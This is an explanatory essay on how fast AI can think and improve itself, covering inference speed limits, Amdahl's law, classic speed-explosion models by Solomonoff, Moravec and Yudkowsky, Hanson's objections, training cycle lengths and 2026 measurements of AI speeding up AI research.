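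Language models also need a long chain of steps for each small piece of thought. They write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. To produce a token, the model passes the text through about a hundred layers, one after another, each with at least two large matrix multiplications. According to the LessWrong post, an older Nvidia chip, the A100, needs about 100 microseconds for a multiplication that uses the hardware well. Two hundred in a row take 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens a second. In those 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times, while a neuron at its peak rate fires four times.

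Adding chips helps only up to a point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how fast a model could run if speed were all that mattered. For each token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory, which goes faster when many chips each read a share. But the chips also have to combine their partial results after every multiplication, and this takes longer when there are more of them. In simplified form,

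time per token = exchanges × time per exchange + model size / (chips × memory bandwidth)

Adding chips shrinks the second term but enlarges the first, so beyond a certain number, more chips slow the model down. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, reaches its maximum of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. Each token requires 320 exchanges between chips, which take about 60% of the time. The maximum for GPT-4, based on an outside reconstruction of its design, is 56 tokens a second on 173 chips.

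Communication delays limit a large model's speed more than memory bandwidth does. In Erdil's approximation for large models, halving the delays cuts the time per token by 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by 21%. The time per token also grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this closely, at 4 milliseconds per token for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. A developer who makes a model better by making it larger also makes it slower, unless the hardware or the design improves as well.

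Counting one matrix multiplication as one step of a neuron gives a rough comparison of serial speed. At 200 steps a second, a chain of neurons would need 1.6 seconds for the 320 steps that Llama 3 70B can complete in 4.3 milliseconds. By this measure, the chips are about 375 times as fast, which is a large advantage but far less than ten million times.

Special hardware could be much faster. In the comments on the LessWrong post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a model its own multiplier, much as each connection in a brain has its own synapse. Such a machine might run about a million times as fast as a brain, but a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100. Another commenter objected that signals would take too long to cross that much silicon and that the layers would still have to run in order. The engineer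 suggested using many small chips with optical links between them, but agreed that nobody would build it soon, because slower systems that share their hardware bring in more revenue from the same silicon.

### How fast current models write

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how many tokens a second a model produces for one user. Its page on *Claude Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic model from September 2026, gives 62.2. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, it reported 71.0 one time and 54 another, so the result depends on when and how one measures. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Models built for speed are much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which collects Artificial Analysis's measurements, lists Mercury 2 at 1,075 tokens a second in June.

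A token is on average about three quarters of an English word. For comparison, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses a figure of 120 words a minute for a fast typist. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, and adults read silently at about 240.

| Activity | Words per minute | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 120 | 1 |
| Speech | about 150 | 1.25 |
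| Silent reading | about 240 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 2,400 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 2,800 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 2,400 to 3,200 | 20 to 27 |
| Mercury 2 | about 48,000 | 400 |

Zheng and Meister conclude that people perceive and think about as slowly as they move their fingers, at roughly 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces about that much, because readers can guess much of what comes next in English, so each letter carries only about one bit. Memorising a Rubik's cube takes hardly any movement, but the rate is similar. Competitors who solve the cube blindfolded have to memorise it first, and one record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 65 bits, so the rate was about 12 bits a second.

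Words per minute are still a poor measure of thinking speed. Most leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, while people do much of their thinking without words, so a model may need thousands of tokens for a problem that a person solves with a few notes. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026, the five highest-scoring entries took between 14 and 42 minutes per task, and between one and six minutes to begin an answer. Token rates also leave out the time an AI agent spends running programs and waiting for their results.

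The comparison also leaves out some of the models' advantages. Models read text much faster than they write it, because they can process all the words of a document in parallel. They can also run all 168 hours of the week, compared with an employee's 40, which multiplies any speed advantage by about four.

### Faster, more numerous and better minds

A developer can get more thought out of AI by making it faster, running more copies or making it better at thinking. A thousand copies of a model that each produce 60 tokens a second produce 60,000 in total, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one still advances at only 60 tokens a second. Running a model faster and running more copies both use chips, so a developer with a fixed number of chips has to trade one against the other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast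 at twice the price per token. A customer with a fixed budget can therefore choose between up to 2.5 times the speed and twice as many tokens at normal speed.

Making researchers faster usually speeds up progress more than adding researchers does. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52% faster. If research consisted only of thinking, doubling every researcher's speed would make progress 100% faster, because they would do the same work in the same order in half the time. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in industry. Intel could have afforded many more researchers, but it didn't double their number to develop new chips twice as fast, presumably because most of the discoveries it needed depended on earlier ones.

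Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people over the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and young chess stars coordinated the crowd. It played far above the level of its best members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the crowd's forum. AI copies would also coordinate better than a crowd, since one copy could pass its whole skill to the rest.

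Thinking faster or adding more thinkers can't replace ability. Some people never understand linear algebra however long they study, and Yudkowsky remarks that an immortal mouse wouldn't either. Greater ability can save time, because a better thinker takes fewer wrong turns, and it can raise the success rate. A token rate doesn't measure these gains. In OpenAI's simulations of computer work, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded at 72.6% of tasks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded at 65.7%.

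### What fast thought does to a research cycle

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a fraction *p* of the job runs *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is now called Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is an instance of it. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, with 60 spent on thinking and 40 on experiments and training runs. If thinking becomes fifty times as fast, the 60 days shrink to 1.2 and the cycle takes about 41 days. Even if thinking took no time, the cycle would take 40 days. The second column of results shows a cycle with only 5 days of waiting.

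| Speed-up in thinking | Cycle with 40 days of waiting (days) | Cycle with 5 days of waiting (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 46 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 41.2 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 40.0 | 5.0 |

In the first cycle, doubling the speed of thought saves 30 days, but going from fifty times human speed to a million times saves little more than one day. Beyond fifty times human speed, the length of such a cycle depends far more on the amount of waiting than on the speed of thought, and researchers disagree about how much waiting AI research requires.

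Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but fast researchers would keep working during an experiment. At fifty times human speed, an AI could fit about five and a half years of thought into a 40-day wait, and use it to analyse old data, plan the next experiment or find a cheaper test. The generation time would stay near 40 days, but the gain per cycle could rise.

Faster thinking also makes it more worthwhile to shorten experiments. Halving the 40 days of waiting would cut the original cycle from 100 days to 80, but it would cut the cycle with thinking sped up fiftyfold from 41 days to 21. Yudkowsky expects investment to move towards whatever is slowest, and suggests that instruments are slow today partly because there was little reason to make them faster than their users. Most laboratories close overnight, which implies that their pace is limited more by researchers than by equipment.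 In astronomy and high-energy physics, where every minute of instrument time is booked, faster thinkers would mostly still have to wait. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because it involves almost no waiting.

The closed laboratories are good evidence that thinking is the slow part now, but they don't show much about what would happen with a fiftyfold speed-up. A laboratory that uses its instruments eight hours a day can use them at most three times as much before it needs more or faster ones. Yudkowsky concedes that new instruments take far longer to build than new software, and compares this delay to the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's reactor slow. He imagines a superintelligence that takes over the world in four days and complains that it waited twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-made proteins.

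### Sandberg's bottlenecks

On a mailing list, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked which of seven factors would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself: economic growth, available investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware demand, bandwidth, or speed-of-light delays. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that none of them was likely to prevent an explosion. By an explosion they meant a rise from human level to roughly a hundred or a thousand times that level, starting from an AI that understood its own design.

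They expected money to be no obstacle, since governments would fund such an AI as the United States had funded the Apollo programme. A shortage of hardware would slow only the beginning. If the first such AI needed a supercomputer, developers might build hundreds more but not a million within a couple of years, and after that hardware would get cheaper. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could run the same software on faster hardware. This last reply now looks weak, because clock rates have risen little since the mid-2000s and faster hardware would need new chip technology. If AI researchers run on the chips that they improve, they have to wait for each new generation before it speeds up their thinking.

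Loosemore and Goertzel used the brain to estimate how much bandwidth and light delays would limit an AI's speed. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, so an electronic system of the same design could run a thousand times faster before communication held it back. This reasoning is sound for a machine built like a brain, but today's language models have a different design. Erdil calculates that communication between chips already limits them at speeds of tens or hundreds of tokens a second.

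They took the slowness of experiments more seriously, and admitted that nobody can fully know in advance how much intelligence can shorten them. Growing a silicon crystal takes a fixed time, but a clever researcher might get the same information from a much smaller and quicker experiment. They also noted that companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. It would be an odd coincidence if laboratories had run out of talent just as they reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments, so experiments can probably be made faster.

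The argument from coincidence makes some speed-up likely, but a thousandfold explosion needs a very large one. For the 100-day cycle to run a thousand times as fast, it would have to take 2.4 hours. Even with instantaneous thought, the 40 days of experiments and training would have to shrink at least 400-fold. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, but they assume that the speed of physical experiments would not become a significant limit. In AI research, many experiments are computations, which faster or more plentiful chips can shorten, but research on new chips still has to wait for silicon crystals to grow.

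## Models in which researchers run on the computers they improve

The oldest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion assume that the designers of computers are themselves programs, so each faster computer makes its designers think faster and finish the next one sooner. These models leave out the time it takes to manufacture chips. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a *speed explosion*. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work. Once human-level programs do that work, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

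### Solomonoff's two equations

The argument goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, tracked two quantities. One is *c*, the size of the computer science community, which includes both people and machines that do equivalent work. The other is *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and they grow according to

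d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

The first equation describes a steady budget for artificial computer scientists. If *R* is 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, and it buys more as computing gets cheaper. In the second equation, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the original community would double computing power per dollar every four years.

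Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives d*c*/d*x* = *R*/(*A* × *c*). It follows that *c*² − 1 = (2*R*/*A*) × (*x* − 1), and putting this back into the first equation gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A* × (*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

For large *c*, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so it becomes infinite in a finite time with any positive budget. This takes about 4.5 years if *R* is 1, 11.0 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.4 years if *R* is 0.01. (Solomonoff's printed values, 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, are about a tenth of a year too high.) Dividing the budget by 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computing soon makes up for the smaller budget.

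Solomonoff's own forecast used the middle value. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. With the price halving every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. If ten million dollars were spent each year from then on, the equations would reach infinity around 2036. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down near that date, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold first.

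The equations also give the path to that hundredfold growth:

| Years since the start | Size of the community | Computing power per dollar | Time to double computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | about 8,700 | 15 days |

By the last row, manufacturers would have to halve the price of computing every 15 days. The model therefore requires an implausibly fast chip industry well before any quantity in it becomes infinite.

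The designers in this model become more numerous rather than faster, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". The difference matters because extra researchers usually add less than extra speed does. Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In an afterthought, he argued that even this was too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate people can. By contrast, a speaker in an Epoch AI discussion of the economics of AI thinks standard growth models are wrong to imply that a sudden surge of researchers can speed up progress without limit, because only so much research can happen in parallel.

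The model still reaches infinity with moderate diminishing returns. Adding λ and β from the Jones-type model changes the second equation to d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*^λ × *x*^(−β). By the same derivation, the community then grows roughly in proportion to *c*^((1 + λ)/(1 + β)), which leads to infinity if λ exceeds β. A hard limit on parallel research would prevent the infinity, because the percentage growth rate of computing power would stop rising once the community reached the limit.

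### Moore's law in subjective time

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008) considers chip engineers who think faster as their chips improve. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which it uses loosely to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. The historical record can't show whether this growth depends on calendar time or on the time engineers spend working, because people have always thought at the same rate. Calendar time and working time would diverge if the engineers were whole brain emulations running on their own chips.

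Yudkowsky assumed that progress depends on *subjective time*, the time that passes for the engineers themselves, and that the rest of the economy runs on the same chips. If *y* is subjective time in months and the starting speed is 1, then

d*y*/d*t* = 2^(*y*/18)

If the engineers move to new chips only after each full doubling, the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. In the continuous equation, they benefit from every small improvement as soon as it is made. The first doubling then takes 13 months, and speed reaches infinity after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

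The same method works for any pattern of progress, including one with long interruptions. Suppose chips would have stagnated for ten years with human engineers. The emulated engineers would need ten subjective years to get past the obstacle. If their chips had already doubled in speed eight times, the engineers would be running 256 times as fast as people, and those ten years would take two weeks of calendar time.

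This holds only if the work that ends the stagnation speeds up as much as thought does. Yudkowsky assumed that robots would give the engineers faster sensors and manipulators at the same pace as thought sped up, but noted that if these were the scarce resource, the equation should use their rate of progress instead. If the speed of the sensors and manipulators doubled every four years of their own time, the continuous version would take about 69 months rather than 26.

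To test how strong a feedback loop is, Yudkowsky imagined giving engineers better computers but no new knowledge. Emulated engineers would run, and so make progress, 64 times as fast on chips from six doublings in the future. He guessed that, for human engineers at Intel, computers from ten years in the future or the past might change the 18-month doubling time by only a month or so.

Two commenters on the essay thought that Yudkowsky had underestimated the existing loop. Tim Tyler pointed out that Intel also benefits from its chips indirectly, because outside companies use them to write its software tools and build its equipment. Jed was a former Intel employee who had worked in process engineering. Chip designers use physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a circuit, and more computing power lets them leave smaller safety margins. Jed estimated that computers from ten years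 in the future might make design cycles hundreds of times as fast.

### How much faster each generation must be

The roboticist Hans Moravec published the same equation nine years before Yudkowsky. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies the speed of computers, *V*, so that *V* = *e*^*W*, because independent improvements multiply. For example, a better algorithm may halve the computation a task needs, and a better processor design may double the computation the same transistors can do. If computers produce all new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then d*W*/d*t* = *V*, and speed reaches infinity at a finite date.

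Moravec thought it more realistic that people would keep contributing at a steady rate while computers gradually overtook them, which makes the equation d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*. Speed still reaches infinity, but for a long time its growth is hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential. With a doubling time of 18 months, speed would be 5% above the exponential trend six and a half years before it becomes infinite, and 58% above it 26 months before. A long record of steady progress is therefore weak evidence against this kind of explosion.

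Moravec soon judged *V* = *e*^*W* "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation to search. Under weaker assumptions, growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but speed still reaches infinity in a finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec thought speed could grow with the square of knowledge if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) found that any exponent above 1 is enough for speed to reach infinity in a finite time.

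The threshold is easier to picture in generations of machines. Suppose that each generation takes 18 months of subjective time to design, and that the designers always run on the latest machines:

| Speed of the *n*th generation (first = 1) | Successive design times (months) | Total for infinitely many generations |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 18, 9, 6, 4.5, … | infinite |
| *n*² | 18, 4.5, 2, 1.1, … | 30 months |
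| 2^(*n* − 1) | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25, … | 36 months |

The squared series finishes before the doubling series because its first few improvements are larger. As Ord restates the result, the total design time is finite only if the *n*th generation is faster than the first by slightly more than *n* × log *n* × log(log *n*) and so on. A speed explosion can therefore happen even if Moore's law doesn't stay exponential, as long as each generation takes roughly the same amount of thought and nothing except thought takes time.

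### Speed without intelligence

A machine that thinks faster isn't necessarily more intelligent, so Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, though they reinforce each other. In Chalmers's example, a machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Intelligence would take about 14.5 years to double without the gain in speed, but doubles in just under four years with it. Both speed and intelligence pass every finite level by the end of the fourth year.

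If gains in intelligence shrink quickly enough from one generation to the next, faster designers would reach a limit sooner but could not exceed it. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would total about 21%, even after infinitely many generations.

A pure speed explosion would also look different from inside and outside. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the emulated citizens notice nothing unusual about their own lives when faster chips arrive, but see the planets slow down in the sky. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter develops this contrast in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. He argues that if a whole virtual society speeds up together, its members experience progress at a normal pace, while people outside see an explosion that they soon can't follow. The duration that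 matters to anyone outside who has to respond is the one measured in outside time.

Progress looks normal to the researchers only if everything they depend on speeds up with them. If the chip factory still ran at its ordinary speed, a three-month production step would seem to last 250 years to a designer who ran a thousand times as fast as a person. Progress in chips would then seem to the researchers to slow down, even while it sped up in calendar time.

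### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the model in an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He complained that the word "recursive" was ambiguous. If it meant accelerating growth, he argued, nobody had shown that growth would accelerate when researchers speed themselves up. The word could also mean a loop in which each factor helps the next to grow, but many such loops don't produce accelerating growth.

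Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. Adding a recursion means making progress depend on its own accumulated output instead of on calendar time, and the result can still stall. For example, a self-optimising compiler is a program that translates code for a computer and can translate itself into a faster version, but after it does this once, there is nothing more for it to improve. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky still hadn't said how strongly one factor must affect another for the loop to count as strong.

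In the speed model, designers who are twice as fast finish the next doubling sooner as long as it takes less than twice as much work as the last. Chips have stayed well below that threshold. By the rough count for 1971 to 2014, each doubling took only about 15% more research effort than the one before. Adding this increase to the stepwise model raises the total time from 36 months to about 42.

Hanson also objects that the model leaves out most of what drives growth, and this objection is harder to answer. He argues that dozens of factors usually develop together, many of them speeding one another up, and that this usually produces exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors and ignores the rest can derive infinite growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, had made a similar point about Moravec's equations in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list thread. He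 predicted diminishing returns and growing friction as more computers and people had to coordinate. Another participant added that such models were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

The historical figures in Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) support the objection. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, but over the last few centuries scientific progress had doubled only about every 15 years and consumption per person every 35. Fast growth in computing had evidently not made everything else grow as fast. The comparison doesn't refute the speed model, because human researchers didn't run on those computers, but it suggests that whatever stays outside the feedback loop will continue at its own slower pace.

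Hanson's historical example of a self-improving team is Douglas Engelbart's group, which built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. The team invented the mouse and pioneered hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak, because better tools made Engelbart's engineers only slightly faster at engineering. This distinction is reasonable, but it means we can't use the example to predict what would happen in a stronger loop.

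### Physical limits and factories

Solomonoff noted that the fall in computing costs had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that the belief that more would follow was only a faith based on past performance. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to eventually stop both the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion, but doubts that human thought is near the limit.

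A distant limit on speed hardly changes how long a speed explosion lasts. In the stepwise model, researchers become a million times as fast after 20 doublings, which happens about 90 seconds before the 36 months are up. Whether the limit is a millionfold or much higher therefore makes almost no difference to the duration. A production step that doesn't speed up with thought makes a very large one. Suppose that 12 of the original 18 months are thought and the other six are fabrication, which always takes six months:

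| Doublings in speed | Human designers (months) | Everything speeds up (months) | Fabrication stays at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 54 | 31.5 | 39 |
| 5 | 90 | 34.9 | 53 |
| 10 | 180 | 36 | 84 |
| 20 | 360 | 36 | 144 |

If fabrication time is fixed, growth settles at one doubling every six months. That is three times the pace of human designers, but a millionfold improvement takes 12 years instead of three.

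Jed's account of Intel points to the same obstacle. Developing a new manufacturing process takes many physical experiments, and faster computers wouldn't speed up many of them. Since the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Jed doubted that Intel would run hundreds of times as many design cycles. It would more likely use the faster simulations to try radical designs, such as chips with far more internal parallelism or ones that compute with probabilities. The generation time might then stay about the same while the gain per cycle rose.

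### Which assumptions hold for today's AI

Today's AI systems fit some of Solomonoff's assumptions well. They are expensive to train but cheap to copy, as he predicted, so more computing power means more artificial workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, twice as fast as Solomonoff assumed. With that rate and *R* still at 0.1, his equation reaches infinity after 6.9 years instead of 11.0.

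Language models fit the speed version less well. Yudkowsky could count extra parallel hardware as extra speed because a brain already does most of its work in parallel. Extra chips speed up a language model only to a limited extent, so cheaper computing mostly buys more copies, which duplicate some of each other's work. A pure speed-up avoids this duplication.

Neither version matches how work is divided today. Each of Solomonoff's machines replaces a computer scientist, and Yudkowsky's emulations do every job in the economy, including building factories. Current systems do parts of the work, and people do or supervise the rest at human speed. Factories also still run at ordinary speed.

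If an AI found ways to both train and run its successors faster, each generation could arrive sooner than the last without waiting for factories to produce new hardware, at least until training time could not be shortened further.

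## How long a cycle of software self-improvement takes

A cycle of the software loop can take from a few hours to more than three months, depending on which part of the AI system changes. Developers can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon, but training a new model from scratch takes about three months. Published estimates suggest that training time would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, as long as training runs also get shorter.

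### From new prompts to new models

The quickest changes, such as rewriting the prompt, adding a tool or reorganising the scaffold, leave the model itself unchanged. A developer or an AI system may write one in seconds or minutes, but testing whether it helps takes hours or days.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change an existing model, usually over days or weeks. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

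Pretraining is the longest step in the cycle. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading training run at about three months. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still gave three months or more, a figure they took from a July 2025 report by Epoch AI. Training runs were getting longer at the time of that report, and Epoch AI expected this to stop by around 2027.

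This table shows how much each kind of cycle would have to add to raise efficiency tenfold in a year, which is roughly the recent trend:

| What changes | Example of a cycle | Cycles per year | Gain needed per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scaffolding | 1 day | 365 | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 26 | 9% |
| Pretraining | 3 months | 4 | 78% |

To sustain a gain of 0.6% a day, someone has to find a new improvement every day. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an analysis of improvements made after pretraining. A single technique often helped as much in its own domain as a fivefold increase in training computation, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. A fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress at the recent rate. However, Forethought warns that such gains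 may shrink steeply while the underlying model stays the same. Developers would then go through many short cycles on one pretrained model until the gains became small, and would need a new pretraining run to go much further. Chan and colleagues also see repeated improvement of one model as a way around long training runs, but consider it unclear how far this can go.

### Why release dates are a poor measure

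The generation time of the software loop is the time from when a model starts doing research to when its successor does. A model can start doing research before it is released, so the relevant date for the feedback loop is the start of internal access, not the release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a chart of staff output that marks these two dates separately for Claude Mythos Preview.

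Some models are never released to customers. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a 2024 report that Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and decided not to sell it. Anthropic reportedly used Opus instead to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by writing training data for it and helping to score its answers.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. All three were unreleased, so a list of releases would have missed them.

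Even knowing when training ended isn't enough to determine the generation time. Those three models appeared within about three months, the length of one pretraining run. Anthropic may have made the later ones by training an earlier one further, or it may have overlapped several long runs. With overlapping runs, a laboratory could finish a model every month even if each took three months to train. But a new model can only help design runs that haven't started, so the full loop would still take at least three months.

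Release dates can also make the loop look faster than it is. If a developer releases three successive versions of one pretrained model, the time between them reflects the fine-tuning cycle, which is much shorter than the pretraining cycle. In early 2025, release dates instead made the loop look slower than it was. Forethought's retraining note put the gap between releases of leading models at one to two years, several times the length of a training run. Research, testing and business decisions took up the rest of the gap.

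### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

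Anthropic's tests of research skill show that its models help most with speeding up code and are less reliable at deciding what to do. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test the models' decisions, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's proposed next step better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

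OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, although the company also had more chips. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

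Working out what more code means for the pace of AI progress takes two steps. The first is from code to the output of a researcher. In July, METR (2026) published a calculation by its researcher Thomas Kwa, who treats research output as a combination of coding and everything else. In the simplest version, researchers who merge *M* times as much code become more productive by a factor of

*U* = *M*^*b*

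where *b* is the share of their time that went into coding before AI. With *M* = 8, a share of one third gives a factor of 2, and a share of one half gives 2.8. Kwa shows that the answer changes little if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One reader objected that code that is easy to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. If coding and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, someone who had spent half their time on code could at most double their output of useful code. An eightfold rise would then mean that most of the extra code was worth little. In a May survey of AI use (METR, 2026), participants estimated that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

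The second step is from researchers' output to AI progress, which also depends on chips and experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. It puts the required speedup at about eight times in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and about forty times by Anthropic's own account.

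METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* measured progress more directly, drawing on eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace had risen 1.9-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

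The result surprised some specialists. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the spring, the writer Benjamin Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's evidence is later and comes from inside the company, so it deserves more weight. If AI did cause most of the doubling, a requirement that researchers work forty times faster looks far too high, since even the staff's estimates are far below that.

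There are still reasons for caution. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. A faster trend can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At about that time, developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length, while AI was doing little of the research.

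A doubled pace also doesn't show whether Anthropic's cycles became shorter or the gain in each one became larger.

### Estimating the returns to research

Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating only while *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from past human research. Their best evidence is an Epoch AI study of computer vision, which gives a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

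Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days and researchers never duplicate one another's work. With an *r* of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings would take 81 days in total.

Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden adapted Epoch's figure to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, for the Forethought simulation of August 2025. They did it in five steps:

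| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training yields more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
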